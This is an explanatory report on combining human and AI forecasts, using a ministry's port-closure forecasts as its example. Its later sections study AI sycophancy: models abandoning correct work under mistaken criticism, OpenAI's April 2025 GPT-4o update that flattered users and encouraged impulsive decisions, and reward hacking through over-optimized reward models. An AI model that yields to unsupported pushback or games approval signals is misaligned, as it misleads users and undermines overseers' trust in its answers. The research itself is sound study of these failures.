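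$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest possible shared error (the covariance of the two signals once the truth is fixed), $\delta$ is the model's minimum covariance with the truth, and $\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)$ is the noise in the expert's signal. The right-hand side minus the left is her margin. Her guaranteed reduction in mean squared error is the squared margin divided by the variance of the model's signal:

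$$\frac{\left(\delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)} - \gamma\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_{AI})}.$$

Let the truth have a variance of 1 and the expert's signal a variance of 0.5, of which 0.25 is noise. Her mean squared error without the model is 0.50. If $\delta$ is 0.4 and the model's signal has a variance of 1, the right-hand side of the condition is $0.4 \times 0.25/0.5 = 0.20$.

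| Shared error $\gamma$ | Weight on the model's signal | Guaranteed gain | Mean squared error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.4975 |
| 0.20 or more | 0 | none | 0.50 |

If the expert and the model share no error, she adds a fifth of the model's signal to her own forecast. For example, if she predicts 6,000 containers above average and the model predicts 10,000 above average, she revises her forecast to 8,000 above average. With a shared error of 0.15, she can safely add only a twentieth of the model's signal, which guarantees a reduction of half a percent in her original error.

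The formula comes from weighing a cost against a benefit. If she adds $b$ times the model's signal, her mean squared error changes by

$$b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi_{AI}) - 2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta - \phi_H,\ \phi_{AI}).$$

The first term is the variation she takes from the model. The second is the benefit, which depends on the covariance between the model's signal and $\theta - \phi_H$, the part of the truth she missed. That covariance is at least as large as her margin, and the best cautious choice of $b$ is the margin divided by the variance of the model's signal. If the margin is zero or negative, then for any positive $b$, some model consistent with everything she knows would make her forecasts worse.

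A model that offers no guaranteed gain may still be useful. Suppose the model's covariance with the truth in the last row of the table is really 0.6, not the minimum of 0.4. An expert who knew this could reduce her error to 0.46, but she needs outcomes to learn it. Alur and colleagues had plenty of resolved questions when they combined their system with a prediction market. Their fitted combination gave about a third of the weight to the system, even though it was less accurate than the market.

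Byun and Wilder's proof also leads to a simpler form of the condition, which is that the model's minimum covariance with the truth must be larger than its covariance with the expert's forecasts. In the example, its covariance with her forecasts must be below 0.4, and she can measure that covariance before any questions resolve. A model that follows her forecasts more closely therefore needs a higher minimum covariance with the truth before she can safely use it.

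### Tests with GPT-5

Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on two datasets. The first was 181 questions from ForecastBench, which they gave to GPT-5. For the second, people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the effects of 43 social-science survey experiments run between 2016 and 2022. The table shows mean squared errors, which for yes-or-no questions are Brier scores. The two columns use different scales.

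| | ForecastBench | Social-science experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| Model | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| People, recalibrated | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Recalibrated people combined with the model | 0.154 | 0.00510 |
| Error correlation | 0.963 | 0.216 |

Recalibration adjusts people's forecasts based on how such forecasts turned out. For the social-science experiments, it halved their error, and adding the model's predictions reduced the remaining error by less than 3%. If recalibration also works on new experiments, an organisation would gain far more from studying its experts' past errors than from giving them this model. On ForecastBench, combining human and model forecasts brought no visible gain.

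The researchers also tried to make the model's errors differ from people's by changing its prompt. Some prompts told it to estimate the human error and adjust its forecast in the opposite direction, to take a contrarian position, to reason differently from its first attempt or from a human forecaster, or to ignore the background information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset they tested made the correlation between the model's errors and people's negative.

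The contrarian prompt on the social-science experiments asked for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. The correlation fell to −0.338. The model's own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combination fell to 0.00490, about 6% below that of the recalibrated people alone. With only 43 experiments, luck can't be ruled out as the reason for the improvement.

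Some prompts backfired. On ForecastBench, the correlation rose to 0.995 when the model received a summary of the human forecasts and instructions to correct them, and to 0.985 when it received a person's reasoning and instructions to reason differently. The model may have moved towards the views it was supposed to avoid. A ministry that wants an independent second forecast should therefore not show the model its expert's forecast first.

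### Problems with the ForecastBench correlation

The raw ForecastBench errors are implausibly large, about twice the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Someone who tosses a coin and then declares certainty scores about 0.5. The people in this dataset scored 0.514, though Byun and Wilder describe them as expert forecasters. Lu's expert forecasters had a mean score of 0.157 on a different set of questions. (Lu's finding that they beat o3 relied on their median, 0.0225.)

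Another clue is that the contrarian prompt, which told GPT-5 to be unreasonable, cut its error on ForecastBench from 0.451 to 0.216. This could happen if "yes" and "no" were swapped in part of the data, if some forecasts were matched with the wrong outcomes, or if the questions had unusually surprising answers. The paper does not explain the figures, so anyone relying on the correlation of 0.963 should first check how the researchers computed the errors.

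Even the recalibrated score of 0.154 may not show much skill. If 19% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 19% to every question would also score 0.154. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) recommends comparing Brier scores with this kind of forecast. Byun and Wilder do not report the share of events that happened.

A high correlation can also arise without any shared mistakes. Suppose two people know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen. For each event, they separately toss coins to choose a forecast of 40% or 60%. If the error is the outcome minus the forecast, as in Byun and Wilder's prompts, the variance of each person's errors is 0.26. Of this, 0.25 comes from the outcome, which is the same for both. Their error correlation is therefore $0.25/0.26$, or about 0.96, even though their guesses are unrelated and $\gamma$ is zero.

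The ministry can avoid this problem by taking the resolved questions on which the model gave a higher probability than the expert, and checking whether more of the events happened than she expected. If she gave 30% on each of 20 such questions, she expected six events. Nine would suggest that the model's forecasts reflected information that hers missed, but nine or more would also happen by luck about one time in nine. The ministry should then do the same for questions on which the model gave a lower probability.

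The answer may differ by subject. Byun and Wilder fitted a rule for combining people's predictions with a model's on all topics but one, then applied it to the one left out. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, this rule's error was about six times that of a rule fitted to the same topic. On other topics the two rules differed little, and on some the rule fitted elsewhere did better. A weight that works for strikes may therefore be wrong for storms, and the ministry would need outcomes for both to check.

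### A second person when the first disagrees with the model

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and a model answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the model's answer, decides. The expert therefore doesn't have to decide how much to trust the model. *Confirmation trees* introduced the method in 2023, and several of its authors also worked on the later research.

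Write $h$ for the probability that a person is right and $m$ for the probability that the model is. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the tree is right with probability

$$hm + h^2(1-m) + h(1-h)m.$$

The first term covers questions the first person and the model both get right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If each person is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than the model alone.

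Shared mistakes can remove that advantage. Suppose the same model is right on 86% of the questions the first person gets right and 66% of those she gets wrong, while the second person is right on 82% of the first group and 42% of the second. The people and the model are no less accurate overall, but they now tend to fail on the same questions.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
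| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 73.0% |
| Confirmation tree | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Model alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found the pattern in the right-hand column on all six datasets they analysed. The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people but less accurate than the model alone. The tree even beat majorities of 15 people.

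Two of the datasets contained geopolitical forecasts. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition supplied 52 questions, 1,055 forecasts by 111 people, and a statistical model that worked from time series. On these questions, the tree was right 10.4 percentage points more often than the majority. On 422 ForecastBench questions, with 21,302 forecasts by 500 members of the public, it was right 4.5 points more often. The model here was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, so a current model might give different results.

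The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote across the six datasets, with the smallest reduction in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. A majority vote always needs two people, and a third if they disagree, while the tree always needs one person and sometimes a second.

In five of the six datasets, people's answers agreed more with each other than with the model's, after allowing for chance. An organisation that already asks two colleagues for their opinions may therefore get more varied answers by replacing one of them with a model. But if the model is clearly more accurate than the staff and nobody requires human approval, these results are a reason to use the model alone.

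Berger and colleagues had to turn every probability into a yes or a no, so 51% and 99% counted as the same answer. A better method could use the information this loses. According to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, Felipe Yáñez and colleagues combined human and machine judgments weighted by confidence, and the combination could beat either alone, even where the AI was already better than people.

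The ministry can also choose the cut-off between yes and no to suit the stated objective. If it wants to miss few closures, it can count any model probability above 20% as a yes. When the model gives 30%, two people would then have to say no before the ministry dismissed the risk. The lower cut-off would also produce more false alarms.

### Compared with giving people the model's advice

Many organisations show the model's answer to one person, who then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with the tree on ten datasets, including medical images, fake videos, online reviews and predictions of rearrest, but no geopolitical forecasts. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would add work for an organisation that now uses only one.

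The tree did better because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first answer, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree, who had not already given an answer, sided with the AI in 71% of these cases.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people who saw the AI's advice. Advised people who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice. The second person in the tree rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, even though they had never seen it. Some cases evidently mislead both people and AI. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people, and since the AI was right in 77% of cases, the tree was more accurate overall. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its lead with an AI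 that was right only about 53% of the time.

The tree's accuracy also depends on how accurate the people are. It did worse than AI advice with an explanation in three comparisons, all on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, a task people got right only 51% of the time. Because the second person is needed less often, the researchers suggest reserving that role for the most experienced staff.

The second person sees only the questions on which the first person and the model disagree, so she can't catch the wrong answers they agree on. In the example with shared mistakes, they agree on a wrong answer for about 10% of questions, compared with 6% if mistakes are independent. The ministry could send her a random sample of the questions they agree on, mixed in with the disagreements. She would still miss errors that all three share, so the ministry should also score the agreed answers once the questions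 resolve.

Keeping the judgments independent may also become harder. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult in private. If both port experts ask the same chatbot before answering, the ministry will record three judgments, but all three may rest on one model's mistake.

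## What a model does when a reviewer objects

Nobody argues with the model in a confirmation tree, but a reviewer working in a chat window can type an objection to the forecast and get a new answer within seconds. That answer may correct an error or make a correct part of the forecast wrong, and it may include an apology in either case.

A *false reversal* occurs when a model abandons correct work after mistaken criticism. For example, the transport ministry's briefing might correctly say that the harbour pilots broke off pay talks on Tuesday, but the model changes the date after a reviewer insists that this happened last month. A *missed correction* occurs when a model fails to fix a real error after valid criticism. For example, the briefing might count maintenance days as port closures, and the model defends the count after a reviewer points this out.

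### Measuring both errors

If the ministry counted only false reversals, the best model would be one that never changes an answer. If it counted only missed corrections, the best would be one that accepts every objection. *Balanced accuracy* prevents this by averaging two success rates:

$$\frac{(1 - p_{FR}) + p_{SC}}{2},$$

where $p_{FR}$ is the share of correct items that the model spoils after mistaken criticism, and $p_{SC}$ is the share of wrong items that it repairs after valid criticism. Suppose a reviewer objects to 100 statements in the ministry's briefings, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong.

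| Model | Right statements kept | Wrong statements repaired | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes anything | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Always accepts the reviewer's version | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Checks before changing | 40 | 35 | 75% |

This score gives both kinds of objection equal weight, but a good reviewer is right more often than she is wrong. If 90 of her 100 objections are valid, the model that always accepts her version leaves 10 errors. The model that checks leaves 29, because it spoils 2 of the 10 right statements and fails to repair 27 of the 90 wrong ones. In this example, checking leaves fewer errors only if more than about 27% of her objections are mistaken. The ministry therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are right before it decides how readily the model should accept their objections.

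### A record made before the criticism

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please a person beyond what the evidence supports, and developers can strengthen it by training on people's approval. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tried to reduce it without any training. Before the model receives the reviewer's message, it writes a private list of its main claims, the evidence for each, and the probability that each is right. It then receives the message together with this list and some rules for using it:

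- If the model gave the claim at least 50% and the criticism is vague, it keeps the work and asks what is wrong.
- If it gave the claim at least 50% and the criticism is specific, it checks the point and changes the work only if the check finds an error.
- If it gave the claim less than 50%, it fixes the claim, or asks a question first when the criticism could refer to several weak claims.

In one coding task, a simulated user complained that a program's handling of cookies "doesn't seem right" without naming a failing case. Without a record, the model apologised and rewrote the code, and the new version failed three of the 153 tests that the original had passed. With a record, the model kept the code and asked which case needed changing.

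Bui works at Google and tested five of its Gemini models. The paper is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed. In one test, the models answered very hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, received criticism and answered again.

| Gemini model | False reversals without record | False reversals with record | Final accuracy without record | Final accuracy with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
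| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70.2% | 14.9% | 27.6% | 44.1% |
| 3.5 Flash | 66.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% | 48.8% |
| 3.6 Flash | 35.0% | 12.5% | 53.1% | 56.9% |
| 3.8 Flash | 20.0% | 6.2% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 4.0 Argon | 7.5% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 63.8% |

The weakest model gained the most. The strongest model's false reversals fell only from six to five out of 80, while its final accuracy fell by the equivalent of seven answers out of 160. The loss must therefore have come from correcting fewer wrong answers. Bui's counts imply that, across all five models, the number of wrong answers corrected after criticism fell from 144 to 99 out of 400, assuming that all 400 were wrong at first. The record made the models less likely to change their wrong answers as well as their correct ones.

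On SycEval, another test of how models respond to pushback, the record reduced false reversals in all five models but lowered balanced accuracy in four. Gemini 3.5 Flash's false reversals fell from 9.4% to 5.4%, but its balanced accuracy implies that successful corrections also fell, from about 64% to 46%.

Results were better when the criticism included a concrete hint. On 476 exam questions, half with a valid hint and half with a mistaken one, the record raised the balanced accuracy of the four Flash models by 6 to 7 points. Telling the models to be extremely stubborn did almost as well, trailing the record by 0 to 2.4 points. Without a hint, Flash-Lite's balanced accuracy was 25.6%, lower than that of a model that never changes an answer. A model told only "that's wrong" has to find the right answer itself, and it may abandon a correct answer or replace one wrong answer with another.

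### Why the timing matters

A second test is more like the review of a ministry briefing. Each model started with 20 finished reports or calculations. Fifteen were good and received mistaken criticism, and five were flawed and received a valid correction. The table combines the results for all five models.

| Method | Acceptable after review | Good drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
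| No record | 58 of 100 | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the criticism | 65 of 100 | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before the criticism | 89 of 100 | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

In the last two rows, the model had the same instructions for writing the record and the same rules for using it. The only difference was whether it wrote the record before or after reading the criticism. Writing it afterwards produced less than a quarter of the gain from writing it before.

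Bui's evidence on the cause comes from reviews of computer code. After a complaint that named no fault, the models' confidence fell about as much for parts that worked as for parts that did not, and in the strongest models it fell more for the parts that worked. The complaint therefore did not help the models find the error. A record written after the complaint starts from the lowered figures, and the model then uses those figures to decide how seriously to take the same complaint, so the complaint in effect counts twice. This explanation fits the results, but Bui did not examine the models' internal workings to confirm it.

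With the record, the strongest model did slightly worse on this test too, producing 18 acceptable reports instead of 19. A difference of one report is too small to show that the record did harm, but the model already kept all 15 good drafts without it, so the record could not have improved that result.

A one-line instruction to stand firm unless the reply contained new evidence worked nearly as well as the record. In another set of runs on the same 20 cases, the models produced 64 acceptable reports out of 100 without help, 94 with the record, 92 with the instruction, and 97 with the most extreme stubbornness prompt. Three-quarters of the criticism in this test was mistaken, which favours standing firm, and the valid corrections were evidently clear enough that models told to stand firm still accepted most of them. An organisation could try the one-line instruction first and add a record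 only if it still sees false reversals.

### When the record preserves a guess

Recording a model's claims before it sees a reply can greatly reduce accuracy when those claims are guesses. In a test on financial analysis, the models gave a first answer and then received a reply. The four Flash models' first answers were often wrong, and more than 70% of the replies to them contained a useful correction. Recording claims first cut the share of tasks that Flash-Lite got right from 66% to 20%. The other three Flash models fell from 74% to between 42% and 52%, while the strongest model fell only from 86% to 84%. Writing the record after the reply, which had helped little with reports, kept scores close to those without any record.

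None of Bui's tests involved forecasts of future events. A probability that a port will close seems closer to the financial guesses than to code that has passed its tests, because nobody can check it at the time of review. But reviewers can check some of the claims behind it. The ministry's model could record that talks broke off on Tuesday (from the union's statement, 95%), that most past disputes ended without a closure (from 40 cases, 90%), and that this dispute resembles the earlier ones (no check, 55%). A reviewer who knows the union's new leader can then challenge the third claim without casting doubt on the first two.

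The ministry should not use the percentages as a hard rule. When Bui made models keep every claim they had put at 75% or more, whatever the reviewer said, balanced accuracy in code review fell to about 50%, the score of a model that never changes anything.

A model that keeps notes from one exchange to the next can also come to treat criticism as evidence. In one coding session, the model correctly left its work unchanged after a vague complaint, but in its next set of notes it cited that complaint as evidence that the work needed revision. After another complaint, it rewrote the program, and the new version met only one of the six goals the original had met. Any forecasting system that stores notes between sessions could have the same problem, so its operators should record reviewers' objections separately from the evidence for or against them.

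### When new evidence arrives

A reviewer's message may contain news as well as an opinion. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, introduced a test called EvolveCast to see how much news changes a model's forecast. It contains 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. The model gave a probability as of the day the question opened, then received a headline and gave another as of the headline's date. The researchers compared the model's change in probability with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

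The researchers conclude that models often moved in the right direction but not far enough. The evidence that they moved in the right direction is thin. Each change was up, down or none, so random guessing would match the crowd about a third of the time. The models matched it in 21% to 35% of cases. When the researchers asked only for the direction, without any probabilities, the best model reached 49%.

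The test may also understate how much models respond to news. Models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not report that a headline was worth one percentage point, yet even a tiny movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. The crowd had also seen everything published since the question opened, whereas the model received a single headline. However, giving models the whole sequence of headlines did not help, and the two larger models agreed less with the crowd as a result.

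In a further test, the researchers put the crowd's current forecast in the prompt and found no measurable improvement. This is surprising because the models were scored against that same forecast and could have done well by copying it. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and may have been unable to use the information. In Byun and Wilder's results, by contrast, GPT-5's errors became even more like people's when it received a summary of their forecasts.

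Nobody appears to have repeated EvolveCast with larger models, but two related studies, neither of which included a reviewer who objected, suggest that larger models make better use of evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models received news sources and market prices. GPT-5 and Grok 4 generally stayed close to the market, though with somewhat more cautious probabilities, and Claude Sonnet 4 was especially unlikely to give very high ones. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks two versions of DeepForecaster as they research 408 questions. Their Brier scores generally improved between the first and last recorded forecasts. Their confidence also rose, though more confident forecasts were not always better.

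The ministry can check a model's forecasts for one fault, entrenchment, before the outcomes are known. A forecaster who uses evidence properly has already allowed for any change she can foresee, so her current forecast should not predict whether the next change will be up or down. If the model's forecasts above 50% usually rise after further reasoning and those below 50% usually fall, the model is probably reinforcing its first view. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this on Metaculus and Polymarket questions.

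### How far an opinion should move a forecast

Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the port will close, and the reviewer replies, "I think it will close." She offers no reason. Her opinion is still evidence if she has tended to be right before, and Bayes' rule says how much it is worth. Write $C$ for a closure and $R$ for the reviewer's prediction of one. The new probability is

$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \text{no } C)\,(1 - P(C))}.$$

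The ministry's records show that she predicted a closure in 60% of the cases in which one followed and in 40% of those in which none did. The forecast should therefore become

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} \approx 0.39.$$

A rise of nine points is justified, so a jump to 70% would be 31 points too high. The table compares this reviewer with two others. The last two columns show how much each response would add to the expected Brier score, compared with the justified forecast.

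| How often the reviewer predicted a closure: before closures / before non-closures | Justified forecast | Cost of staying at 30% | Cost of jumping to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 30% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 60% / 40% | 39% | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| 80% / 20% | 63% | 0.110 | 0.005 |

Ignoring the reviewer in the middle row adds very little error to the forecast, while obeying her adds more than ten times as much. The model should move most of the way to the view of the reviewer in the bottom row. A jump to 70% is a serious error in the first case and nearly correct in the second, so the ministry can't recognise sycophancy from the size of the change alone.

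The reviewer's record has to come from cases in which the model already had similar evidence, or the calculation will count shared evidence twice. The estimate also needs many cases, because with only 20 closures and 20 non-closures, the difference between 60% and 40% could easily be due to chance.

Repeating an opinion should not change the forecast again. If the reviewer types the same sentence three times and the model treats each as a new opinion, its forecast will rise from 30% to 39%, then 49%, then 59%. Giving a reason can justify another change, because the model can check it. If she adds that the port authority has published a closure notice, and the model finds the notice, the forecast should rise well above 70%, whatever her track record.

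### Separating evidence from deference

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked each model for its initial probability of an outcome and for the probability of some evidence with and without that outcome. They used Bayes' rule to calculate from these answers what the model's forecast should be after the evidence, and compared this with the forecast it gave. The tasks included predicting how a negotiation would end and judging whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable.

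The researchers then added an opinion that the outcome would occur, attributed either to somebody with a common first name or to the user. Any extra movement when the opinion is the user's is due to who holds it. They measured shifts on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows these as equivalent movements from 50%.

| Model | No opinion | A third person's opinion | The user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
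| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 50% | 49% | 76% |

All the models shifted more toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was a third person's, but these are small or older models. Most of GPT-4o mini's 10-point shift would have happened whoever held the opinion. Without the third person for comparison, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy. The tiny Llama model shifted only toward the user's opinion.

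Sycophancy can also make a forecast look better. Some models adjusted their forecasts too little after real evidence, then shifted toward the user's opinion, which brought them closer to the figure that Bayes' rule required. The researchers call this being right for the wrong reason, since the models would have shifted just as much toward a mistaken opinion.

However, their standard leaves out the reviewer's opinion. The calculated forecast accounts only for the evidence, so even the nine-point shift that the opinion of the ministry's reviewer justifies would count as a departure from it. The third person doesn't solve this problem, because the model has no information about that person's record.

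Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models a record of how accurate a source had been. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when, according to the prompt, the claim's source had been correct on a higher percentage of earlier questions. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

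The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made little difference, which is hard to explain if the models were simply trying to please the user. The researchers think factual sycophancy is mostly a fault in a useful ability. The models revise their answers when they receive new information, but they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claims.

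That makes sycophancy harder to remove without side effects. In a test in which half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the prompt described the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's resistance to suggestions may appeal to a ministry worried about sycophancy, but it made the model harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

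Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect. The more they reduced a model's agreement with the user, the more they reduced its agreement with reliable sources. One possible reason is that both kinds of agreement depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, the researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Both models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources, while their general abilities hardly changed.

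These were factual questions, and none of the models had to produce a probability. The ministry could run its own version by sending the model the same unsupported objection with different descriptions of the reviewer's record, then comparing the changes in its forecast with those that Bayes' rule gives. It should keep the objection's wording fixed, because wording may also affect the forecast. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares how much models update when the same information appears as something they have learned and as something that "someone said".

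### Models that review each other

The reviewer can also be another model. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three models 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model made a forecast with reasons, read the forecasts and reasons of all three, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one model. In some groups every model had the same background information, and in others each had a different part.

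The researchers scored forecasts by *log loss*, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. A lower score is better.

| Group | Before the exchange | After the exchange | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
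| Copies of one model, separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

In the first row, the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%, which reduced log loss by about 4% beyond what the group had already achieved by taking the median. Only this result of the four was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a standard correction for running four tests. Copies of one model gained nothing and may have done slightly worse. Similarly, in the machine Delphi panels, copies of one model moved towards agreement without necessarily becoming more accurate.

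The researchers had expected models to benefit from sharing facts that the others lacked. The experiment could not test this properly, because the background information, which Gemini had summarised from Metaculus comments, did not measurably improve forecasts even before the exchange.

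## Training a model on users' approval

When a model gives in to a reviewer in a chat, the effect normally ends with the conversation. If a company trains the model on its users' reactions, the same tendency can reach everyone who uses it. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

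### The GPT-4o update

The last stage of OpenAI's training is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives scores from several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How much weight each signal gets affects how the trained model behaves.

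The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that a port will stay open. The main signal gives 0.8 to an answer that corrects him and 0.5 to one that agrees, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the correction scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If it has half the weight, the agreeing answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own.

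Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in several ways:

- **Offline evaluations**, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** on OpenAI's staff spent time talking to the model. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy.

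OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used to train the update. A model that had only become better at winning approval would therefore pass these tests.

The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update, and now calls that the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

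OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give its expert testers' impressions more weight. It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reason to block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It would release some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

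The cause is less clear. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem that signal caused. The case does show that good approval figures can accompany a harmful change, but it involved a single update, so it isn't evidence of drift over repeated cycles.

### How a model learns to predict approval

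People can rate only a small share of the answers a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people would approve of. OpenAI does not describe how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward, but it presumably needed a similar prediction because newly written answers have no ratings yet.

In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and developers adjust its weights until the scores predict people's choices as well as possible, using the formula

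$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

Suppose the transport ministry's reviewers compare thousands of pairs of draft forecasts and usually prefer the longer draft, because drafts that use more evidence tend to be longer. The reward model may then reward length itself. If the ministry trains its forecasting model on these scores, the model can earn a higher reward by writing more without finding more evidence. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

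### Too much of a good reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can push a model towards high predicted approval before its answers get worse. Paying people for enough ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion weights. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then selected answers that the small models scored highly and compared those scores with the large model's, which they treated as the true reward.

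One method of selection was *best-of-n*, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger $n$ means stronger selection. The researchers measured how far the selected answers had moved from the starting model's usual ones by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the true reward closely followed

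$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly selection helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the harm builds up. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level of zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, these points are $d = 2.5$ and $d = 5$.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
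| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The predicted reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward model's scores will not see the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted their results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

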